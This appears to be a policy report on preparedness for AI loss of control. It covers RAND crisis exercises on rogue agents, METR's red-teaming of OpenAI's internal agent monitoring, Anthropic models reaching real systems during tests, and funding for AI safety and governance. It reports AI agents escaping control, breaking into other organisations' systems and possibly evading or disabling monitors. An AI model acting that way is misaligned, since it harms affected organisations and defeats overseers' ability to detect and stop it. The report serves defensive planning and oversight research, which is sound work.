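The British government has corrected its pandemic planning and now prepares for all five routes by which a disease can spread, instead of assuming a particular one. An AI plan could similarly cover the places from which a system might keep acting, including the developer's own machines, rented servers, stolen accounts and copies of open-weight models. The plan would then still be useful if the next escape were very different from the last.

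### Two countries at the second level

Britain and Australia are both at the second of the four levels of planning. The third requires a written procedure that covers AI. A generous reading would count their crisis systems, which could in principle deal with any emergency, but it would also count those of almost every country with a disaster agency, whether or not its officials had ever thought about AI.

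Australia is slightly closer to the third level, because its government has publicly assigned major AI incidents to a particular framework and promised to look at the roles involved. It could reach that level by adding AI to the list of hazards and naming a minister, an agency and a plan for it, which it could do when the framework is reviewed each year. Britain has the stronger technical institute, and DSIT has already written scenarios for loss of control. But Britain has yet to announce which department would be responsible for the emergency, or what evidence of an escape would be enough to convene COBR before anyone was hurt.

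## Crisis exercises held by governments and AI companies

Neither Britain nor Australia has announced who would lead the response to an escaped AI model. Table-top exercises are a cheap way to expose such gaps, because officials talking through a simulated crisis soon reach a decision that nobody has been assigned to make. Two RAND reports describe seven such exercises on AI emergencies, three with European officials and four in which participants played the US president's senior advisers. Only the American scenario involved an AI system out of control. AI companies also hold exercises, but they have published almost nothing about them.

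### A crisis caused by criminals

RAND Europe ran its three exercises with senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026), published in July, presents the findings. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, helped develop the sessions, which drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

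In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. Under RAND's "Day After" method, participants receive a briefing on an invented crisis and say what the government should do. They then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and reconsider their answer.

This crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer had public money and political support. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had some influence over the developer and could consider restricting access to the model. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. The officials' influence over FlowGPT's developer then became much less useful, because criminals could download the competitor's model instead.

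The scenario involved criminal misuse rather than loss of control. FlowGPT followed its users' instructions, and nobody had to search for an escaped copy or consider whether the model would resist being shut down. Even a perfect performance by the cabinet would have shown only that it could handle criminals with powerful tools.

Several of the officials' difficulties would also arise if a model escaped. They struggled to decide when a growing number of attacks became a national crisis. They also found it awkward to act against a company that the state had promoted, since this meant admitting a failure of governance and harming a strategic asset. Acting against the company would be even more awkward after an escape, because the government would need its engineers to help stop the model.

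The officials came away with six priorities, most of which would also help with loss of control:

| Priority | The problem in the exercise | How it applies to an escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation thresholds agreed beforehand | Officials debated what they were facing instead of responding | The threshold should depend on what the AI has done, since there may be no damage yet |
| Regular reviews of cyber defences | Agencies did not know which essential systems were most exposed | Much the same as for criminals |
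| Independent experts who can evaluate models | The government relied on the developer's own account of the risk | More important, because the developer may not understand what has happened either |
| Targeted crisis communication | Broad warnings and silence were both less useful than practical advice for those most at risk | Cloud companies would need advice first, so that they could look for copies |
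| International arrangements that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow | Essential once a copy may have crossed a border |
| A regular flow of information from developers | The government knew only what the developer chose to share | The same, with less time to ask |

Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. This is realistic with a national champion like FlowGPT, but less promising for a government that, like most, buys a small share of an American company's services.

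The officials also considered whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. The right answer probably depends on the kind of emergency. Wide sharing can tip off criminals and reveal a country's weak points, but the case for it is stronger when a model has escaped, because the model might be running in an adversary's data centre.

### An attack with no known author

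RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on rogue agents deals much more directly with loss of control. Beginning in spring 2025, RAND researchers ran the scenario four times over two months, with only small changes between runs. According to RAND, each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

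By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The current officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and some of the former officials had been deputy secretaries. Everyone in the fourth session had government experience, but only one of the 12 participants in the third did. The results therefore partly reflect what policy analysts think officials should worry about.

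In the first turn, the participants learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The briefing did not identify the attacker.

The second turn was set a week later. Participants received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

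During the first turn, every group argued about who was responsible. RAND does not report how many participants favoured each explanation, but the responses they proposed were incompatible:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
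| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

A president who guessed wrong about who was to blame could be sending warships towards Taiwan while the agents spread through Chinese data centres that only Beijing could close. In every group, someone suggested investing in faster attribution. The groups also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences for essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

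The list of no-regret measures may be the most useful result for anyone writing a plan. These measures do not depend on the attacker's identity, so a plan that begins with them lets officials start work while the investigation continues. In July 2026, attribution took days even though OpenAI and Hugging Face were both willing to cooperate. Some no-regret measures can still cause harm. Isolating a data centre, for example, also cuts off its innocent customers.

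### What the participants could not do

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but participants thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. A shutdown would need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them foreign. Some participants wanted physical off switches in case an attacker had compromised the software. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights if many networked products had such switches.

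The participants had similar trouble deciding which essential infrastructure to take offline before the agents reached it. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The list was a reasonable starting point, but a minister could not use it to decide which water company to call first.

They also lacked a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, find out who owned it or establish whether the attack was an accident. Much of the necessary expertise is in private companies, so some participants suggested quickly partnering with AI developers. In the second turn, the participants wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer concluded in a separate paper may not be viable. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone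 and computer networks the government would use to organise its response.

Two groups discussed what the government should tell the public. Some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others warned that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to recover. The groups agreed only that the government would need a message for the public.

The participants most wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They said the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one. More than a year later, the federal government still has no published plan for loss of control. All four groups also said they would need to cooperate with China, and there has been more progress on this request. The incident channel that the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles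 the proposed back channel on rogue AI.

### What an exercise can and cannot show

RAND's researchers chose this format because nobody yet understands how an AI crisis would unfold. Exercises are good at revealing which facts a decision depends on. The finding about attribution is fairly convincing because it came up in four sessions with different people. Hugging Face's decision to call the police in July 2026 later supported it.

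A table-top exercise can show that participants want a measure, such as an off switch, but not whether it would work. RAND suggests that future participants might receive some of the missing capabilities, or a finished playbook to criticise. This would be a better test than another list of requests. The format also influences the findings. The note-takers were looking for key issues, capabilities and playbooks, which helps explain why they recorded many of each.

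The American scenario also made two of the hardest decisions too easy. It began with 26 deaths, so nobody had to decide whether to act on a warning before anyone was hurt. After a week, participants received confirmation that AI agents were responsible. In a real emergency, that confirmation might come much later or be wrong. A harder scenario would follow the earlier hour-by-hour example, with almost no visible damage and no certainty that a copy was running.

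None of the seven sessions rehearsed an existing plan. Participants improvised and then described the plans they would have liked to have, so the sessions do not raise any government to the fourth level of planning. Such a session would still be a good start for drafting a procedure, and it would take only two hours of a minister's time.

Exercises that use real models can test more than a discussion can, but they carry the same risk of an escape as other tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during cyber tests of an Anthropic model. Officials can avoid the risk of an escape by testing the response without a live agent. For example, they could time how long a cloud company takes to find and suspend a harmless program planted on its machines.

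### Executives plan for the day after

In October 2026 Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios in which an AI catastrophe led to a public and political revolt. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. The attack could come from a swarm of agents that had escaped a test, or from a person who found an unexpected use for a model already on the market. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

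A company can plan for an incident itself, by deciding who stops the agents, how to find copies and which governments to call, or for the reaction to it, by deciding what to tell the public and how to influence the laws that follow. According to Curi, the executives were preparing for worst cases but were mainly rushing to educate members of Congress. They did not expect regulation to pass soon, and wanted to shape the policies that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

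A company can have good reasons to plan for the political reaction to an incident. Legislators may write a bad law in a panic, and companies know things that legislators need to hear. The planners expected Democrats to move quickly to shut down AI after the midterm elections, and the party has since won both houses of Congress. But a company's interest in avoiding harsh laws could conflict with the public's interest in a fast response in the first hours, when a candid warning to other companies would also be an admission of fault. It would be safer for the company to decide beforehand that the people handling the incident can send such a warning without asking its lobbyists.

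OpenAI told Curi that it holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". It said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI's description fits a table-top exercise. It leaves open whether any scenario involved an escaped model, how often the teams meet and whether anyone from a cloud company or a government takes part. Before an agent escaped in September, a table-top discussion would probably not have revealed that the kill switch was faulty. To find the fault, someone would have had to use the switch on a running system and check that every process stopped.

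OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a written procedure, which puts the company at about the third level of planning. It may already have reached the fourth, but outsiders cannot tell. OpenAI could publish a short account of each exercise that covers the scenario, the participants and the main failures but omits anything that would help an attacker. RAND's reports show that this is possible.

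### Whether a company would notice

All of this planning depends on someone noticing that a system is out of control. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the July break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, has since published several reviews relevant to how well companies can detect such problems.

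*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that began on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or get around the monitoring.

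METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and some agent activity was not eligible for monitoring at all. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. The findings describe the system as of 21 July, so they are more useful for explaining the summer's slow detection than for predicting how OpenAI would perform now.

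OpenAI has changed a good deal since then. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring, followed by a human response that should come before an incident escalates. The company tests the system on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks. These tests are also a kind of exercise, and they show more about detection than a meeting would, because the monitors either catch the agent or miss it. By 18 November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These are substantial improvements, but outsiders have not tested them as thoroughly as they tested the old system.

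METR's review of Anthropic had a narrower basis, because the reviewers had only the company's internal version of its *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

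That is only moderately reassuring, because a company that relies on its models' limits for safety has to notice when the models exceed them. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for this purpose, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

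Anthropic took at least six months to discover one of four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed the fourth case, which dated from January. The company found that case in August or later.

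Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It deserves credit for being thorough, but the search came after the event. A late discovery may do little harm if the agent stopped when the test ended, but six months would have been far too long if the agent had left a copy of itself running elsewhere.

Outsiders also helped indirectly, because Anthropic found the missing records while collecting material to share with METR. External reviews can be useful even when the reviewers find nothing themselves, since a company that has to show its logs to someone else has a reason to check that they are complete.

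A leading company might now notice an escape within minutes if the agent set off a monitor, but might take months if the agent was working somewhere the company believed was isolated. An emergency plan should allow for both cases. In the second, the first warning may well come from a victim, who needs to know whom to call.

### The cryptography warning as a real test

In December 2026 governments and companies had to pass on a real, urgent warning about AI. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was not a loss of control, since the researchers were checking what the models could do and none escaped. But the companies had dangerous information that governments needed, as they would after an escape.

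The first step seems to have worked. The companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and brought forward the switch to safer encryption in their own systems. Outsiders cannot judge how prompt the companies were because they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

The government had more trouble with the public warning. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. Its notice described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a separate statement that there was no immediate and widespread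 threat.

The two messages are compatible, because a weakness can be serious without being about to cause widespread harm. But readers had to work this out themselves, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how bad the threat was. Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by announcing a different, theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On 5 December the companies and the director of national intelligence issued coordinated statements, and an American official told Axios that "people don't need to hoard food".

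The officials in RAND Europe's exercises had already concluded that specific advice for the most exposed organisations works better than a broad warning. The NSA provided steps to follow, but a single message on the first day stating both the danger and the timescale might have prevented much of the confusion. Such a message would be harder to write if an AI escaped, since officials might not yet know how much danger there was.

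The disclosure was also an easier test than an escape would be. The weaknesses had always existed and a replacement for the vulnerable encryption was ready, so the companies and the government had time to agree on their wording. After an escape, they might have only hours. The companies also had little reason to hide the discovery, because it showed how capable their models were and involved no obvious mistake, whereas a company whose agent had escaped would have to report its own failure.

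Allies heard about the weaknesses through the US government. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cyber agency. According to the article, the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and saw no immediate threat. The companies' joint statement mentions no government except the American one. This route makes sense for a secret that could help spies, and allies hear from officials they already trust. But it works only if the US government is willing to pass the warning on and does so quickly.

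Australia fared much worse earlier in the year. Its government said OpenAI had told it about a breach of the national health-care system 84 days after the breach happened, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Part of the delay may have been the time OpenAI took to discover the breach. In September the company was still reviewing records of its agents' activity going back to January.

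An inexpensive exercise could test this part of the response. A developer would pretend to find one of its agents inside a foreign hospital's network and try to reach someone there who could disconnect the affected machines. The organisers would record how long the warning took to arrive directly from the company and through Washington. If it did not reach the hospital the same day by either route, the governments would know to fix that delay first.

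## How spending on AI compares with the attention given to governing it

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend about $83 million an hour on chips, buildings and other equipment. Measuring how quickly a warning reaches a foreign hospital would take a few days of officials' time. These figures only partly support the view that governments are unprepared because they cannot keep up financially, since the figures measure different things and the missing emergency work would be cheap.

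### What companies, funders and governments spend

The four companies' latest forecasts add up to $720–740 billion of capital investment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They invested $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reported a nearly threefold increase over two years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, also counted SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, and reached a total of up to $828 billion. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence.

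There appears to be no official total for public and philanthropic funding of AI safety research, but some of the larger amounts are known. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the plans of several other donors. The UK AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million and has since grown to £27 million.

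| Funder | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | $354 million | Its published total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026; doubled for a full year |
| Coefficient Giving | $160 million | The grant to Resolution alone |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | Planned for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Planned |
| Alignment Project | About $35 million | £27 million in total, over more than one year |
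| Sum | About $680 million | |

The true total could be much higher, because Coefficient Giving makes many other grants and the table leaves out most government programmes. It could also be somewhat lower, since the Longview figure is a projection and some of the planned money may go to other causes.

Figures for institutes and regulators are older and vaguer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, gives two. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI institute in 2023, and the EU allocated €1 billion, over an unstated period, to implement and enforce the AI Act. Neither sum covers the American institute, CAISI, or the offices in California and New York that receive incident reports.

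No government appears to have published a budget for AI emergencies. Cyber agencies and disaster offices would pay for a response from their general funds, but nobody has worked out how much of that money is available to deal with an escaped model.

| Money for governance or safety | Company investment for each dollar of it |
|---|---|
| Safety research, about $680 million | About $1,100 |
| Britain's institute, about $65 million a year at first | About $11,000 |
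| The EU's AI Act, €1 billion | About $600, if the EU spent it all in one year |
| AI emergencies, no published figure | Impossible to calculate |

These ratios use $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' forecast, and approximate exchange rates. At that pace, the companies would spend the equivalent of the British institute's first two years of funding in a little over an hour and a half.

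### What spoils the ratios

The largest problem is that most of the $730 billion buys chips and buildings, not research. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. If all four companies bought the same mix, servers and networking equipment would cost them $79 billion for each year of use, and data centres between $6 billion and $37 billion. Spreading the cost over those lifetimes lowers the ratio for safety research from about 1,100 to somewhere between 125 and 170. That is still a large gap, and the calculation leaves out the cost of equipment bought in earlier years.

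Much of the equipment is also used to run customers' software and answer their questions, which does little to make models more capable. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested in the third quarter. Higher prices also raise the total without adding computing capacity. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of this year's budget to the rising cost of memory chips.

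The ratio's other figure, $680 million, is just as unreliable because it leaves out what AI developers spend on their own safety research. No funder's list includes what OpenAI spent on its new monitoring system or what Anthropic spent on searching 481 million records. Developers also contribute to shared funds, but the published sums are small. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a fund that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 has a little over $10 million.

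Adding up grants also risks counting the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to one research organisation, but the money comes partly from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding it to their totals would count some of it twice. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported a Canadian contribution to the Alignment Project. The contribution pays for four research projects at up to $165,000 a year each, and the Alignment Project's own total may already include it.

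Even an accurate ratio would not show how much governments should spend on governing AI. A dam costs far more than the siren that warns the town below it, and there is no reason for the two budgets to match. Governments need to know whether they have safeguards against loss of control and whether those safeguards work.

The equivalent for AI would be a duty office that answers at any hour. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness, so two desks take ten. At $200,000 per person, the office would cost $2 million a year, which the four companies invest in about a minute and a half. Almost any government with a cyber agency could afford it. A lack of money is a better explanation for weak model testing, which needs scarce experts and large amounts of computing power, than for the absence of a duty office.

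### The proposal to spend a third on safety

The best-known target compares spending on safety research with spending on AI research as a whole, so the cost of chips and buildings does not distort the comparison. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and 22 co-authors asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

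"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," a 2024 paper in *Science*, estimated that only 1–3% of publications on AI were about safety, while companies were racing to build systems that act on their own. It argued that some unsolved problems, such as overseeing a system more capable than its overseers, need research breakthroughs that will not come from making models larger. That research takes years, so it has to start before the dangerous systems exist. The paper also argued that national institutions would need far more money and expertise than almost any current policy would give them.

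The proposal to spend a third of AI funding on safety reflects a judgment about priorities, not a calculation. The goal was to make safety funding comparable to capabilities funding, and a third of the total is half as much as the other two-thirds. Nobody knows whether that much money, or a tenth of it, would be enough to solve the remaining problems.

The hardest practical objection is that safety work is difficult to separate from commercial work. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could raise its safety spending to a third by relabelling work it already does, and an outside auditor would struggle to prove that the work didn't count. A narrower definition of safety would be easier to check but might exclude useful work, such as improving the security of training systems, which mattered a great deal in July 2026.

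There may also be too few people to spend the money well. If the four large companies had AI research budgets totalling $60 billion, a third would be $20 billion, about 30 times the outside funding in the table above. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) raises a similar question about philanthropy and models how much new money might reach the field and how much the field could use well. But money can expand what a field can absorb. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top researchers. Neither requires a company to find thousands of new experts at once.

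A company that moved a third of its researchers to safety on its own might also fall behind its rivals. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage within one country, but legislators would have to agree on the definition first.

The proposal would do little for emergency preparedness unless funders interpreted it broadly. Better methods of overseeing a model reduce the chance that it escapes, and research on detection would also help responders. But officials can't spend a research grant on overnight staff or on testing whether a cloud company answers the phone. Reserving one per cent of the $680 million for this work would provide $6.8 million, enough to run three of the duty offices described above.

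### The survey of 24 countries

Spending is only an indirect sign of whether a country has working arrangements. Qiao and colleagues looked for these arrangements directly when they carried out the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, including the United States and Britain, eight are upper-middle-income, including China and Brazil, and three are poorer (Egypt, Ethiopia and India).

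For each country, researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions using laws, official announcements and other public documents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave the country a tier on each, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D (lowest). The tier depends on which key arrangements a country has, not on how many. Tiers S and A both count as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Arrangement | Share in tier S or A | Countries out of 24 | What tier A requires |
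|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI risks | About two-thirds | 16 | A responsible body, a risk report, and either regular reports or warnings |
| Safety research | Nearly half | 11 | A national research body or programme, a published report, and either dedicated funding or an official method of assessing risk |
| Incident response | About 40% | 9 or 10 | A plan that covers AI, one supporting arrangement, and either an exercise or a real incident |
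| Cross-border notification and exercises | Under 30% | At most 7 | Taking part in a multinational exercise, plus a sharing agreement or joint notices |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | 6 | An official channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling an incident |

More of these governments monitor and study AI risks than have arrangements to act on them with other countries, which is consistent with what the individual institutions have written. But the percentages are hard to compare because some tests are harder to meet than others. For example, a government needs a law to meet the test for reporting but not the one for incident response, so part of the gap between those two percentages may come from the scoring.

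Six questions determine a country's tier for incident response. The first three are whether an emergency plan or response procedure covers AI (indicator 4.3.1), whether agencies have explicit arrangements for coordinating in an emergency (4.3.2), and whether the country has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since the start of 2024 (4.3.3). The other three concern handling a real incident, reviewing it afterwards and restoring systems.

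To reach tier A, a country must have a plan that covers AI and must have either held an exercise or handled a real incident. Tier S does not require an exercise either. Suppose a country's cyber plan has a paragraph on AI and names a ministry to coordinate the response, and officials once shut down a fraud that used fake videos. That country would qualify for tier A even if its officials did not know how to find an escaped model. The 40% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these countries that have publicly shown they are prepared for loss of control, and the real number could be zero.

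The cross-border result is more encouraging than it looks. At most seven countries reached tier A, but each of them must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, because the tier requires one. At least some of these exercises were probably cyber drills, since the researchers' sources include reports from APCERT, a network of Asia-Pacific computer emergency teams. Officials who already practise together could add an escaped AI model to their next drill with very little extra work.

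The survey has other limits. Researchers recorded "no" when they found no public evidence, so unpublished plans did not count. The criteria are much better at measuring whether documents exist than how good they are. A country with a sound but unused plan could rank below one with a poor plan and many incidents that year.

The sponsor is also Chinese-led, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Some indicators give credit for registering AI systems with the government, which is central to China's approach. However, one of the three co-leads works at the University of Cambridge, and the researchers published their criteria in full and chose not to rank countries overall. Their findings on emergency response don't obviously favour any government.

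### Why governance lags

Wilkinson and colleagues blame the lag mainly on incentives. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and China will not let outsiders inspect the weights and training of its models. Countries without frontier developers mostly want access to AI, and fear that strict rules would drive away investment. The UN cannot overrule its members, and tends to produce weak texts because it seeks consensus.

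They also say that regulators lack knowledge, because companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail. Regulators don't have the computers to test the largest models independently, and their salaries are too low to hire enough people who could. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, more than Britain committed to its new institute for two years.

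This account works well for regulation that would constrain companies, but less well for emergency planning, which would constrain them very little. The better explanation there is probably that no single body is responsible. A science ministry understands the models, a cyber agency has staff on duty overnight and a disaster office has the legal powers, so each can reasonably assume that another will take the lead. Ministers also get more credit for opening a data centre than for a plan that nobody may ever use.

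Funding does not always go to neglected areas. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that funding for governance research came before the publications, while interest in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, was far ahead of its grant funding. It also reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Donors may have regained the lead since then, because the grant to Resolution alone is larger than Britain's original commitment to its institute.

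Lack of attention is no longer a good explanation, since 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN in September 2026, according to the UN's technology envoy.

### The argument that progress needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from this deadlock that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. Their paper dates from March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in. They argue that a crisis makes inaction look worse than cooperation, shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. They do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best".

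They stress that a crisis does not reliably produce good rules. The result depends on how people describe the event, whose authority to act is accepted, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players want the same thing. They compare three cases in detail.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed and credit froze in every major economy at once. Experts understood how the crisis was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries had the powers to act, and the G20 gave governments a place to coordinate. The lasting results included the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the world's financial system, and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in these rules but had to live with their effects.

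In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment, spread to more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. Britain strengthened its central cyber response afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for responding.

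Covid-19 has been cited as a warning for AI governance. The pandemic was large, urgent and worldwide, yet governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and mostly acted separately. The World Health Organization could advise governments but not compel them. The pandemic agreement that followed made some important commitments non-binding and omitted others.

The events of July 2026 are an early test of the argument:

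| | Financial crisis | WannaCry | Covid-19 | The July escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered | All major economies | Random victims worldwide | Everyone, but countries blamed one another | A few companies, mostly American |
| Was the cause clear? | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, once OpenAI had found it |
| Who could act | Central banks and finance ministries | National cyber agencies and companies | National governments, separately | OpenAI |
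| International result | New bodies and bank rules | Clearer norms, few new rules | Little that lasted | Calls, voluntary promises and an agreed US–China channel |

By Wilkinson and colleagues' standards, the events of July were unlikely to produce change, because the harm was small and uneven and no institution had a mandate to deal with it. They still led to a good deal of activity. The Finnish–Norwegian call, the Paris Call and the September agreement between the United States and China all came within four months, though the US and Chinese presidents had already decided in May to restart their talks. None of these has yet produced a binding international rule.

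The response to the OpenAI agents compares less well with the response to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later, in September, governments adopted one convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours and another on mutual assistance. By early December 2026, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. Chernobyl was a far worse event, which partly explains the difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency had also published guidelines on both subjects before the accident, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

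### Tools prepared in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues mainly propose "off-the-shelf" agreements, which officials would draft in calm conditions and governments could adopt quickly when the politics changed. Each agreement would have a fixed core setting out what it covers, what it requires and how countries would check compliance. The rest would be modules that negotiators could choose to suit the emergency, such as a failure in financial markets or an escaped model. Governments could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays, until they were ready to bring the agreement into force.

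They would add several other tools:

- governments would have emergency powers that switch on when an event meets conditions set in advance, under the supervision of courts and legislatures;
- AI institutes would have formal duties in a crisis, with money to carry them out;
- allied countries would share rapid-response teams of technical experts, based in the existing network of institutes;
- developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems;
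- governments would practise attributing an incident together and explaining it to the public.

Many of these proposals overlap with those from RAND and Gruetzemacher. The draft agreements are the most distinctive and probably the cheapest. A short agreement could require a government to tell others when a model may have escaped to their territory.

The proposal to put AI institutes at the centre of a response is less convincing, because cyber agencies are better suited to leading one. A rapid-response team drawn from allied institutes would also have no members in China, where it might be needed most.

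Powers that take effect automatically would work well for modest steps, such as demanding information from a developer, but not for shutting down a cloud region, because a false alarm would do serious damage.

### Rules made without a crisis

The strongest evidence against waiting for a crisis is that the EU, China, California and New York had all adopted rules on AI incidents before July 2026, though no AI disaster had forced them to.

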